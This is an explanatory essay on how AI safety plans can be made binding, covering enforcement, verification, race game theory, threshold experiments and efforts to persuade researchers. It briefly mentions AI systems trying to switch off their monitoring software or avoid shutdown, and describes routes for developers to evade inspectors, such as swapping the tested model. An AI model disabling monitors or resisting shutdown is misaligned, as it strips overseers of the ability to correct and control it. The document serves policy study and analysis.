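# Making AI safety plans binding: persuasion, voluntary commitments and government agencies

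## What it takes to make a safety plan binding

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety plan sets out safety research, tests and stopping conditions for AI developers. Researchers have proposed such plans for the whole field, companies have published them for their own work, and legislatures have begun to write parts of them into law. Drafting a plan is largely a technical job, but getting developers to follow it when doing so loses them money or a lead over a rival is a different problem. Writers on this problem draw more on law, economics and social psychology than on computer science.

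Enforcement is anything that makes following the plan the better choice for an actor who would otherwise depart from it. Fines and court orders are obvious examples, but a colleague's contempt or the loss of a customer can have the same effect.

A plan has to bind researchers, companies and states. Researchers choose what to work on and are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong. Companies own the computers and decide what to train; those that train the most capable general models are known as frontier developers. States can compel the companies on their territory, but no comparable authority can compel states. Success with one group does not carry over to the others, because a careful researcher may work for a careless company, and a careful company may operate in a country whose government wants to win an AI race.

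An invented plan makes the difficulties easier to see. Suppose a frontier developer adopts three clauses:

1. It spends a fifth of its research computing power on safety research.
2. It tests every model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses that model inside the company.
3. It halts training if a named danger sign appears, say a model that tries to switch off the software monitoring it.

### The four parts of enforcement

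An enforceable rule has to be clear enough that two honest people with the same evidence should agree on whether the developer broke it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for that. Somebody also has to detect the breach, and it has to lead to a consequence large enough to matter to that particular developer. Finally, some person or body has to be willing to impose the consequence, even when doing so is expensive or unpopular.

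*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) divides enforceability in much the same way, into whether present or near-future technology can meet the requirement, whether the policy sets up monitoring, and which penalties follow a breach. Regulators must also be willing to impose those penalties. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson, quoted in *Norms in Law and Economics*, held that the best evidence that a rule is operative is that people caught breaking it are routinely punished. By that standard, an unwritten custom can be a stronger rule than a statute with heavy fines that no regulator ever levies.

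Lawmakers often fail to specify who will detect breaches of AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 127 prohibitions on AI, 56 percent of which have no provision for this, and none of the bodies in its dataset has a named duty to monitor a prohibition. Breaches may still be noticed, since most of those bodies are existing regulators with older powers they could use, but the gap suggests that drafters have thought harder about what to forbid than about how anyone would find out about a breach. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the field in general puts most of its effort into the substance of rules and too little into the means of producing and applying them. One of her examples is a register of frontier models, which inspectors need because they cannot check a model without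 knowing that it exists.

### Why the three clauses are not equally enforceable

The computing clause contains a number, but it is harder to check than that makes it look. An auditor with access to the company's usage records could add up the total, but would also have to judge which work counts as safety research. A team studying how to make a model follow instructions more reliably is doing safety research and also improving the product, and a company under pressure can reclassify a good deal of ordinary work without anyone lying outright. The cost of compliance is easier to predict. A developer that sets aside a fifth of its computing power keeps 80 percent for everything else, so to restore the old level it must buy a quarter more (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). This is a large but steady expense that a finance department can plan for.

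A breach of the testing clause has a specific date, because it occurs when staff start using a model before the date on its test report, or with no report at all. Outsiders can't see internal use, but employees can. The clause's weakness is the quality of the test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies have reason to develop safety evaluations themselves, because they can then shape them, which could produce tests that appear rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. A company could then follow the clause exactly and learn nothing from the test. Honest compliance delays each model somewhat and risks an embarrassing result.

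Halting is the hardest of the three. A company gives up almost nothing under this clause until the sign appears, and then it may lose its lead just when the model in training is most valuable. A spotless record is therefore weak evidence that a company would halt, since a company that has never seen the sign has never had to choose. The company also does its own monitoring, so it can decide that the sign was ambiguous or avoid looking for it. The clause is hard to draft because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes of thresholds in general, a low one disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. A halting clause needs to take effect at a defined level of capability, and none of the 127 prohibitions in the middle-power dataset has that kind of trigger.

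For an outside inspector the clauses have more in common than this suggests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a wide range of possible rules as mostly one problem, that of identifying which models, code and data a developer actually used, so that someone can run the right tests on them. It also contains a discouraging piece of arithmetic. If a cheat can choose among several routes, and wants above all to avoid getting caught, the overall chance of detection is the minimum over the routes and not the average:

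P(detection) = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of hidden data centres and 70% of mislabelled training runs, but only 10% of companies that swap the tested model for another. A developer that knows these odds and wants to cheat would swap the model, so the scheme would catch only 10% of cheats. Spending more on finding hidden data centres would not change that figure.

### What persuasion, promises and agencies supply

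Persuasion, public promises and government agencies each supply some of the four parts.

| | Checkable rule | Detection | Consequence | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Usually a general aim; believers fill in the details | Developers watch themselves and one another | Guilt, lost standing among peers | Conscience and colleagues |
| Public promise | The company's own text | Staff, journalists and outside researchers, where they can see anything | Embarrassment, lost staff or customers | Nobody has the job |
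| Agency | Statute and detailed regulations | Inspectors and compulsory reports | Fines and orders to stop | The agency, if it has staff and political backing |

Persuasion looks weak in every column, but it has the large advantage that people who believe in the plan do not need to be policed. A research lead who fears the danger sign will look for it, which an inspector cannot easily force anyone to do. Belief in the plan also helps outsiders, because a worried employee is often the only witness to a breach. To play that role, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), employees need to know the scope of what their organisation is building and feel comfortable raising concerns, and managers need to take those concerns seriously. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) adds conditions for compliance within a company. Each task must have a clear owner, rewards and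 discipline should depend on doing it, and regular drills and protected channels for whistleblowers should show whether it gets done.

A promise gives others a text to compare with a company's conduct. Companies make such promises in their safety frameworks, published documents that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that go with them. A company may have good reason to bind itself this way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes actors who deliberately create an incentive for themselves as a commitment mechanism. But a company can usually rewrite its own promises. *Who Can Say No?* argues that even a signed contract will bind only willing parties, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set by statute. It adds that contracts can still help build expertise and expectations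 while legislators work on the law.

Only a government agency can in principle supply all four parts; persuasion and voluntary commitments cannot. But an agency takes the longest to build, and it has authority only within its own country.

### Where the question came from

Earlier writers made most of these points in some form before frontier developers existed. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, and they disagreed about whether anyone could regulate research into it at all.

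Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed review boards modelled on those in medicine. A panel of AI experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to AGI. Proposals that might lead to AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision to limits on funding to a partial or complete ban. In support, they cited the institutional review boards that have overseen university research in the social and medical sciences since the 1970s, and that proved able to regulate experiments "despite criticism and limited formal enforcement power". The precedent is useful because requiring prior approval makes violations easier to detect, since any unapproved study is already in breach. But a company training a model on its own computers with its own money doesn't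 need anyone's consent, as a university researcher does. The sorting rule was also weak, because researchers had no agreed line between narrow AI and AGI. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) worked out a later version of the idea, based on biosafety review committees, with features from those for human subjects and animal care.

The law professor John McGinnis had already argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that restriction of any kind would fail. In his view, international institutions could not verify restrictions even on nuclear weapons, and AI would be harder. A bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas many routes lead to strong AI and "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage". McGinnis also doubted that persuasion would work. The computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested that researchers swear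 a kind of Hippocratic oath against dangerous work. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, that governments would not let their scientists keep the oath, that industry would pay others to break it, and that even sincere researchers could not tell in advance which discoveries would matter.

His alternative was for panels of computer and cognitive scientists to award government grants, as the US National Institutes of Health does in medicine, to projects that both advanced AI and built in safeguards. He preferred grants to prizes because a prize needs a clear finishing line and nobody could yet define one for safe AI. The scheme is appealing because it needs very little enforcement. A grant for safety work covers the cost of the first clause in the invented plan, which removes most of the reason to cheat. But the grants give nobody a reason to halt,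 and because they would also advance AI, they might make the danger sign appear sooner.

The picture of frontier AI being built in a garage is out of date, because training now takes enormous data centres. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short history of this debate by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, records that Matthew Scherer had argued against this picture by 2015, on the grounds that large corporations and government bodies were taking over AI research and that regulators can find large corporations. It also records an objection from Kaushal and Nolan that has held up better, that regulation gives a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt it.

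Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed these proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They separated what society might do from external constraints on an AI and from designs meant to make it safe from within. Under regulation they listed review boards, public funding for safe research, and international surveillance to catch secret projects. They favoured regulation, mainly because an arms race looked worse, but admitted that they did not know which form would work best. They worried that regulation would need to be global, since a single uncooperative nation might be enough to cause catastrophe. They also worried that regulation might prove ineffective if developers kept only to the letter of the law and privately thought the rules an annoyance and the fears overblown, so convincing governments would not be enough.

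In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), catastrophic risk researcher Seth Baum calls a measure extrinsic if it constrains or rewards AI researchers whether or not they want to build safe systems, and intrinsic if it makes them want to. Earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures. Baum argues that intrinsic factors can decide whether extrinsic measures succeed, because every rule provokes a reaction among the people under it. For example, laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally work even though the authorities rarely enforce them. Some people believe that a ban on burning the American flag would lead people to burn more flags as a protest against the ban.

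These examples establish that the effect is possible, but not how large it would be in AI. The flag case is a conjecture about a ban that does not exist. In the dog case, neighbours can see the offence and scowl at the offender, so informal detection and punishment are easy. Baum's summary omits this, and the public cannot observe a training run in the same way. The claim probably matters most for the testing and halting clauses, where a resentful company can comply in form only, and less for a computing quota, where an auditor can measure compliance.

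Even if one company kept all three clauses faithfully, that would not be enough, as Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) explain in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They call a solution local if it makes one AI safe and global if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous, and they observe that most proposals are local. A local solution protects the world only if something spreads it, such as an international agreement, or if the first AI built on it becomes powerful enough to prevent the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy had called this a "frequently forgotten point". A developer that halts while its rivals carry on bears the full burden of the clause and may only change who builds the dangerous system.

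Turchin and colleagues considered a United Nations agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. They concluded that it would have to act faster and be able to use force, which would make it in effect a world government for AI, and they saw little chance of support for it without a spectacular accident. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. Enforcers then have to stop anyone from acquiring computing resources outside the regime, find those already outside it, and prevent those inside from escaping. All of this gets harder if dangerous capabilities come to need less computing power, because more actors can then break the agreement. For each policy, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an "enforcement breaking point", the computing threshold at which the policy stops being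 effective. Below some such threshold, McGinnis's objection about the garage would become serious again.

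## When belief in the risk is enough to hold developers to a plan

The easiest way to enforce a safety plan would be to rely on developers' own fear of a catastrophe. If everyone able to build a dangerous model believed in the danger, the plan might be self-enforcing, meaning that each developer, given its beliefs and what it expects of the others, would be worse off departing from it. Whether anyone can persuade developers of the danger is a separate, empirical question. But even complete belief does not always lead developers to hold back, and simple game theory helps show when it does.

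### One developer with no rivals

Suppose a developer can skip a set of safety tests. Skipping them is worth G to it, perhaps in months of earlier sales, and adds a probability q of a catastrophe that would cost the developer L. A developer that considers only its own interests runs the tests if

qL ≥ G

Persuasion can raise the developer's estimate of q, and its estimate of L if it had underestimated how bad a catastrophe would be. But L covers only the developer's own loss, and most of the harm from a large accident would fall on other people.

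A company can agree exactly with the public about a danger and still take far too much risk, if it counts only the lives of its own staff. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff, in a country of 300 million people, can take a shortcut that carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the country. If the company counts only its staff's lives, it will take the shortcut for anything over $500 million, but the whole population would value avoiding the risk at $30 trillion.

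People at AI companies care about strangers, which narrows the gap between the company's incentives and the public's interest. Fines and damages can narrow it further by moving some of the public's loss onto the company, though no company can pay more than it owns.

### Two developers

A rival changes the calculation. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of anything. Winning the race is worth V to a developer, and a catastrophe costs each developer L, whoever causes it. If both follow the plan, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects V/2. If one races while the other follows, the racer wins unless its haste causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability q. The racer therefore expects (1 − q)V − qL, and following is the better reply to a follower when

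q ≥ V / (2(V + L))

If a developer would lose as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning (L = V), the threshold is 25%. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the threshold is 5%. A developer that thinks the risk is small may therefore still hold back if it thinks the loss would be enormous.

A developer facing a racer has a different choice. Call the risk from one racer q₁ and the risk from two racers q₂. A developer that keeps to the plan can no longer win, and it still bears the risk its rival creates, so it expects −q₁L. By joining the race it expects (1 − q₂)V/2 − q₂L. Following is the better reply only if

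(q₂ − q₁)L ≥ (1 − q₂)V/2

The extra danger from a second racer has to outweigh that racer's chance at the prize. The table shows what one developer expects when V and L are both 100 and a second racer adds no further risk.

| | Racing carries a 10% risk | Racing carries a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the plan | 50 | 50 |
| It races, its rival follows | 80 | 40 |
| It follows, its rival races | −10 | −30 |
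| Both race | 35 | 5 |

At a risk of 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers race and expect 35 each, when they could have had 50 each by following the plan. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 30%, the better choice depends on the rival. Following the plan is better by 10 if the rival follows it too, but racing is better by 35 if the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

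So persuasion can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by raising both developers' estimates of the risk from 10% to 30%. Restraint is then stable, but so is racing, and a developer worried about the risk may race only because it expects its rival to. If p is the chance that the rival follows the plan, following it is at least as good as racing when 10p ≥ 35(1 − p), so a developer must be at least 78% sure that its rival will follow the plan. At a risk of 60%, it must be at least 22% sure. Developers that see a higher risk need less trust in one another, but they still need some. If they lack it, verification (checking by somebody other than the developer) has to supply it.

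Both developers also have to be persuaded. If one puts the risk at 30% and its rival puts it at 10%, the rival races regardless, and the worried developer's best reply is to race as well.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk. If each racer instead had its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, belief in the risk would do much more to hold developers to the plan. With L = V, following the plan would be the better choice even against a racer once the risk from each passed 33%, so trust would be decisive only between 25% and 33%. With L = 9V, that range would shrink to between 5% and about 5.3%. But accidents seem unlikely to be fully independent, since rival companies use similar methods and could easily overlook the same flaw.

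### Which game describes the real race

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether competition to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an October 2026 event about AI systems that design their own successors. Some participants framed the decision to start that process as a prisoner's dilemma, and others said this framing was wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this framing to advocates of racing, and replies that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

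Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is certain to rush, you have a good argument for rushing too, since winning lowers the risk and brings a world order you prefer. If it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and leading the world may not be worth that. Carlsmith concludes that assuming the worst of an opponent can be self-fulfilling. He also admits that reality may be worse than this example. A government that does not believe in the risk will rush whatever others do, and would not even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down.

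*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. When a catastrophe hits every player equally, the loss appears in everyone's payoffs and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe deters no more than a smaller one. The same happens in the table's bottom two rows, where L doesn't affect the developer's choice, however large it is, because a developer facing a racer bears the risk either way. L does matter against a follower, because the developer would then be creating the risk itself. The result is therefore most convincing where everyone expects somebody to deploy anyway.

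Developers can even end up racing when each of them would prefer that nobody did. In the illustration, at a risk of 60%, two racers expect to lose 40 each, but one that stopped alone would expect to lose 60. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

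### Ten developers

Restraint gets harder as the field grows. With n developers following the plan, each expects V/n, while a lone racer still expects the whole prize, and the threshold for following becomes

q ≥ (1 − 1/n)V / (V + L)

Going from two developers to ten raises that figure from 25% to 45% when L = V, and from 5% to 9% when L = 9V. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a more fragmented industry shifts resources from safety to speed.

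A larger field is also more likely to include a developer who isn't convinced. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of being persuaded, the chance that all ten are persuaded is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one holdout. To get that below 10%, a campaigner would need about a 99% chance of persuading each developer. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the decision effectively belongs to the member who most favours it, who is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

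Independence is a strong assumption here too, because developers read the same papers and see the same accidents, so they may change their minds together. If their views were perfectly correlated, the chance of a holdout would be only 10%. But people who start AI companies are probably more optimistic than average. A holdout does less harm if it has no realistic prospect of building a frontier model, but otherwise it can undo everyone else's restraint, because in an assurance game a developer's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

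### When knowing more about rivals makes things worse

Trust between developers is important, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to be careful about how open they are with one another. In its model, each team has an AI-building capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

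Every team in this model knows the odds of disaster exactly, so there is nobody left to persuade. The teams often skimp on safety all the same. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone, under three assumptions about what teams know. For µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
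|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to plan for an average race, and with only two teams, cutting safety raises its chance of winning too little to justify the added danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it can win only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 keeps a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. But when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot compared with skill, public information can be safer than private information.

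This is an argument against publishing how close rivals are, not against publishing whether they keep to the plan. The two can be hard to separate in practice. A company that releases full results from its dangerous-capability tests shows that it ran them, but also tells its rivals how good its model is. An inspector who reported only whether the company had passed would reveal less. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities has opposing effects on risk, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. So the 2013 result is better read as a warning about close races than as a general case for secrecy.

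In the model, every team chooses full safety when enmity is zero. Convincing a developer that its rival's success would be tolerable may therefore do as much good as convincing it that AI is dangerous.

### When rules and pledges improve on the race

The Anh Han and co-authors have studied when outside rules would help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who either take every safety precaution or ignore them all. Ignoring them makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability p the developer suffers a setback and loses all its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has done better.

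When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than everything else. If everyone ignores precautions, developers collect the prize s times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group are therefore better off with universal safety when p > 1 − 1/s. However, they learn safe behaviour by copying only when the risk is higher still, at p > 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the fear of losing the prize is enough to make developers work safely, and rules add nothing. Between 33% and 78%, rules help because developers would all gain from safety but gradually become reckless without them. Below 33%, forcing everyone to be safe leaves developers worse off.

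The last of these findings should be read with care, because the model measures welfare as the racers' average payoff, and a developer that suffers a setback loses only its own winnings. Han and colleagues found the same boundaries in versions where the racers share the damage, but those versions still leave out harm to bystanders. If a setback could kill people outside the industry, counting that harm would shrink the region where risk-taking raises welfare, perhaps to nothing.

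In longer races, steady income matters more, and safe developers do well at levels of risk where reckless ones would win a short race. Conditional developers, who start safe and then copy their rival's last move, also do well. Adding them to a short race barely changes the outcome, presumably because the race ends before retaliation can hurt. There may be too little time left for developers to restrain each other through reciprocity.

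A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models a race in which developers can first pledge to be safe. The pledge binds only if both sides make it, and either the other developer or an outside institution can slow down a developer that breaks it. A developer that never pledged may take risks without punishment. This reduces unsafe behaviour where rules help, while still allowing open risk-taking where it is beneficial under the model's assumptions. It works partly because the developers that punish cheats also refuse to be safe with anyone who will not pledge, so a developer cannot win easily by refusing to pledge. However, when punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledge and then cheat.

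These results support pledges backed by sanctions, but give little support to pledges alone. They also depend on developers being able to detect cheating and respond to it. A real company has no obvious way to slow a rival. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the offender's public reputation, which is only possible if somebody detects the breach.

People may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played a version of the race in pairs. Each round, safe development moved a player one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Races lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a large prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round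 had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game, and a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance.

The experimenters had predicted that players would choose safety more often when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In a level race, players who had been safe in the previous round had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice if their rival had been unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, and the risk in their game fell only on the player who took it. Still, it is discouraging that raising a clearly stated risk from 60% to 90% made so little difference.

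### When nobody knows where the danger begins

So far, we have assumed that racing carries a single known risk. Many safety plans instead assume that development is tolerable up to some point and catastrophic beyond it. Knowing where that point lies can greatly help hold developers to a plan. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that where the benefit of avoiding such a threshold is high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". No country wants its own shortfall to push everyone past the threshold.

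Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate, so the results could apply to other dangers. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

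When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When only the size of the loss was uncertain (anywhere from €10 to €20), all ten did. When the threshold itself was uncertain, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not its size was also uncertain. Students facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others (about 166 chips, compared with 150) and pledged slightly more, but their groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average.

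The payoffs explain much of this. When the threshold is known and the others have bought 135 chips, your 15 determine whether everyone loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding back one chip raises the risk of that loss by at most one percentage point. That adds at most €0.15 to your expected loss but saves you €0.95, the price of an expensive chip minus the €0.05 it would have returned. Holding back stops being worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

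Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that dividing line with 500 students.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
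| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, so the collapse does happen where the theory predicts. (The figures for the top and bottom rows match those from 2012, so the two papers may share some groups.) All of these students knew that the loss was real and how large it would be, and were uncertain only about where the danger began.

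A warning partway through may increase cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round version of the experiment with 240 people in groups of six, where the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132. They gave significantly more in the remaining rounds than groups that received no warning, and 70% of them reached $120, the average threshold, compared with 30% of the groups without a warning. With only ten groups of each kind, that difference in success could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, had no reliable effect.

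AI developers are much closer to the students with the wide range. At the October 2026 event, Conitzer joined a working group of people who already took the danger seriously but could not agree where it began. They tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems improve themselves. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing computer security to ensuring that an AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer suspects that they had different scenarios in mind.

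A plan can set its own limit, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and developers may well coordinate around it. But everyone knows that slightly exceeding an artificial limit doesn't cause a catastrophe, so fear alone will not hold developers to it the way it held the students to 150 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg argue similarly that when the threshold for climate catastrophe is very uncertain, countries need deliberate enforcement, such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer.

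### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that several advanced AI systems might coexist, and that companies already have reasons to cooperate, for instance on shared safety tests. If a lone racer in the earlier two-developer example with L = V captures only 60% of the market and the follower keeps 40%, following becomes the better reply to a follower once the risk passes about 6%, rather than 25%. The same review raises the question of how users' trust and public scandals might change developers' incentives. A company whose customers would leave after an accident has more to lose than the models account for.

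The basic examples also assume identical developers, but real developers differ. A leader with a comfortable margin can use some of it for safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. A laggard has no such margin. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a potentially self-enforcing pact between unequal rivals, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

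These models represent each company as a single decision-maker, but a company's executives, investors and researchers may disagree about the risk. A plan can survive a reckless chief executive if enough of the staff refuse to abandon it. Investors who want faster growth can also cause a plan to fail even when the chief executive is careful.

Perhaps the models' largest omission is how developers form their beliefs about the risk. In the models, each developer starts with a given probability of catastrophe and chooses what to do. No developer has such a number for a real AI system, so each must judge the risk from evidence that reasonable people interpret differently. A developer that stands to gain V by racing has a motive to find the lower estimates more convincing.

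## Persuading AI researchers and executives

Argument can make a safety plan binding only if someone who builds AI hears the case for the risk, believes it, acts differently at work, and changes what the organisation does. People drop out at every step. Surveys and a few small studies cover belief, but the evidence on conduct is mostly individual cases, many from 2026.

### Getting a hearing

Baum names four tools for making developers want to build safe AI. Norms are shared expectations about what a good researcher does. Respected messengers are people whose opinion developers already value. Framing means presenting safety in terms that appeal to developers. Stigma means making dangerous work shameful. Little research on AI developers existed when he wrote, so he took examples from other fields, such as environmental protection.

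Gates and Burns (2022) later showed 28 machine-learning researchers a set of essays and talks for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones written for a general audience. This fits Baum's advice, but the sample is very small, and people can like an essay without being persuaded by it.

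Poor framing can also cause a backlash. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. He thought they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which made a backlash inevitable. Amodei is not a neutral judge, since some of the people he criticised wanted companies like his to stop. But Carlsmith, who supports restraint, also worries that badly judged efforts could cause backlash or polarisation without improving safety.

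Stigma is probably the riskiest of the four tools, because it works only on people who care what the accuser thinks. Everyone else sees it as an attack by outsiders, and it may provoke the resistance Baum warns about.

Amodei describes a gentler way to spread a norm in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. This is his own account of his own strategy. If it works, it should work best for practices that recruits can see from outside and that would hurt a rival less than losing good staff. Publishing a risk report might qualify, but halting a valuable training run probably wouldn't.

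### Changing beliefs

One of the most careful attempts to argue people into agreement about AI risk mostly failed. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of prediction. For eight weeks they debated and looked for the questions on which their disagreement depended. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

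The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

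The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which affects support for a safety plan because someone who expects the danger in 300 years has little reason to delay a product now. However, most of these sceptics were not AI developers, and they were arguing about the AI of 2023.

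In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and presented them with arguments that AI could be dangerous. The interviews covered whether AI would become generally capable, whether designers could make it pursue what they intended, and whether it might resist being switched off in order to reach its goals. Shermohammed and Gates (2023) found that the researchers were split on the arguments for danger, which concerned the last two questions. Five to six months after the interviews, 51% of the researchers who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

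About three in ten of those whose beliefs changed went on to act (15/51), assuming everyone who acted had also changed their beliefs. That is a respectable result for one conversation. But the researchers reported their own changes to the project that had interviewed them, there was no comparison group, and a "new action" could be quite small.

Some of their objections leave more room for agreement than the split suggests. One common reply was that companies would test AI systems and catch problems before release. Researchers who reject the argument for danger on these grounds assume that something like the testing clause is already in force, and they might well support making it compulsory.

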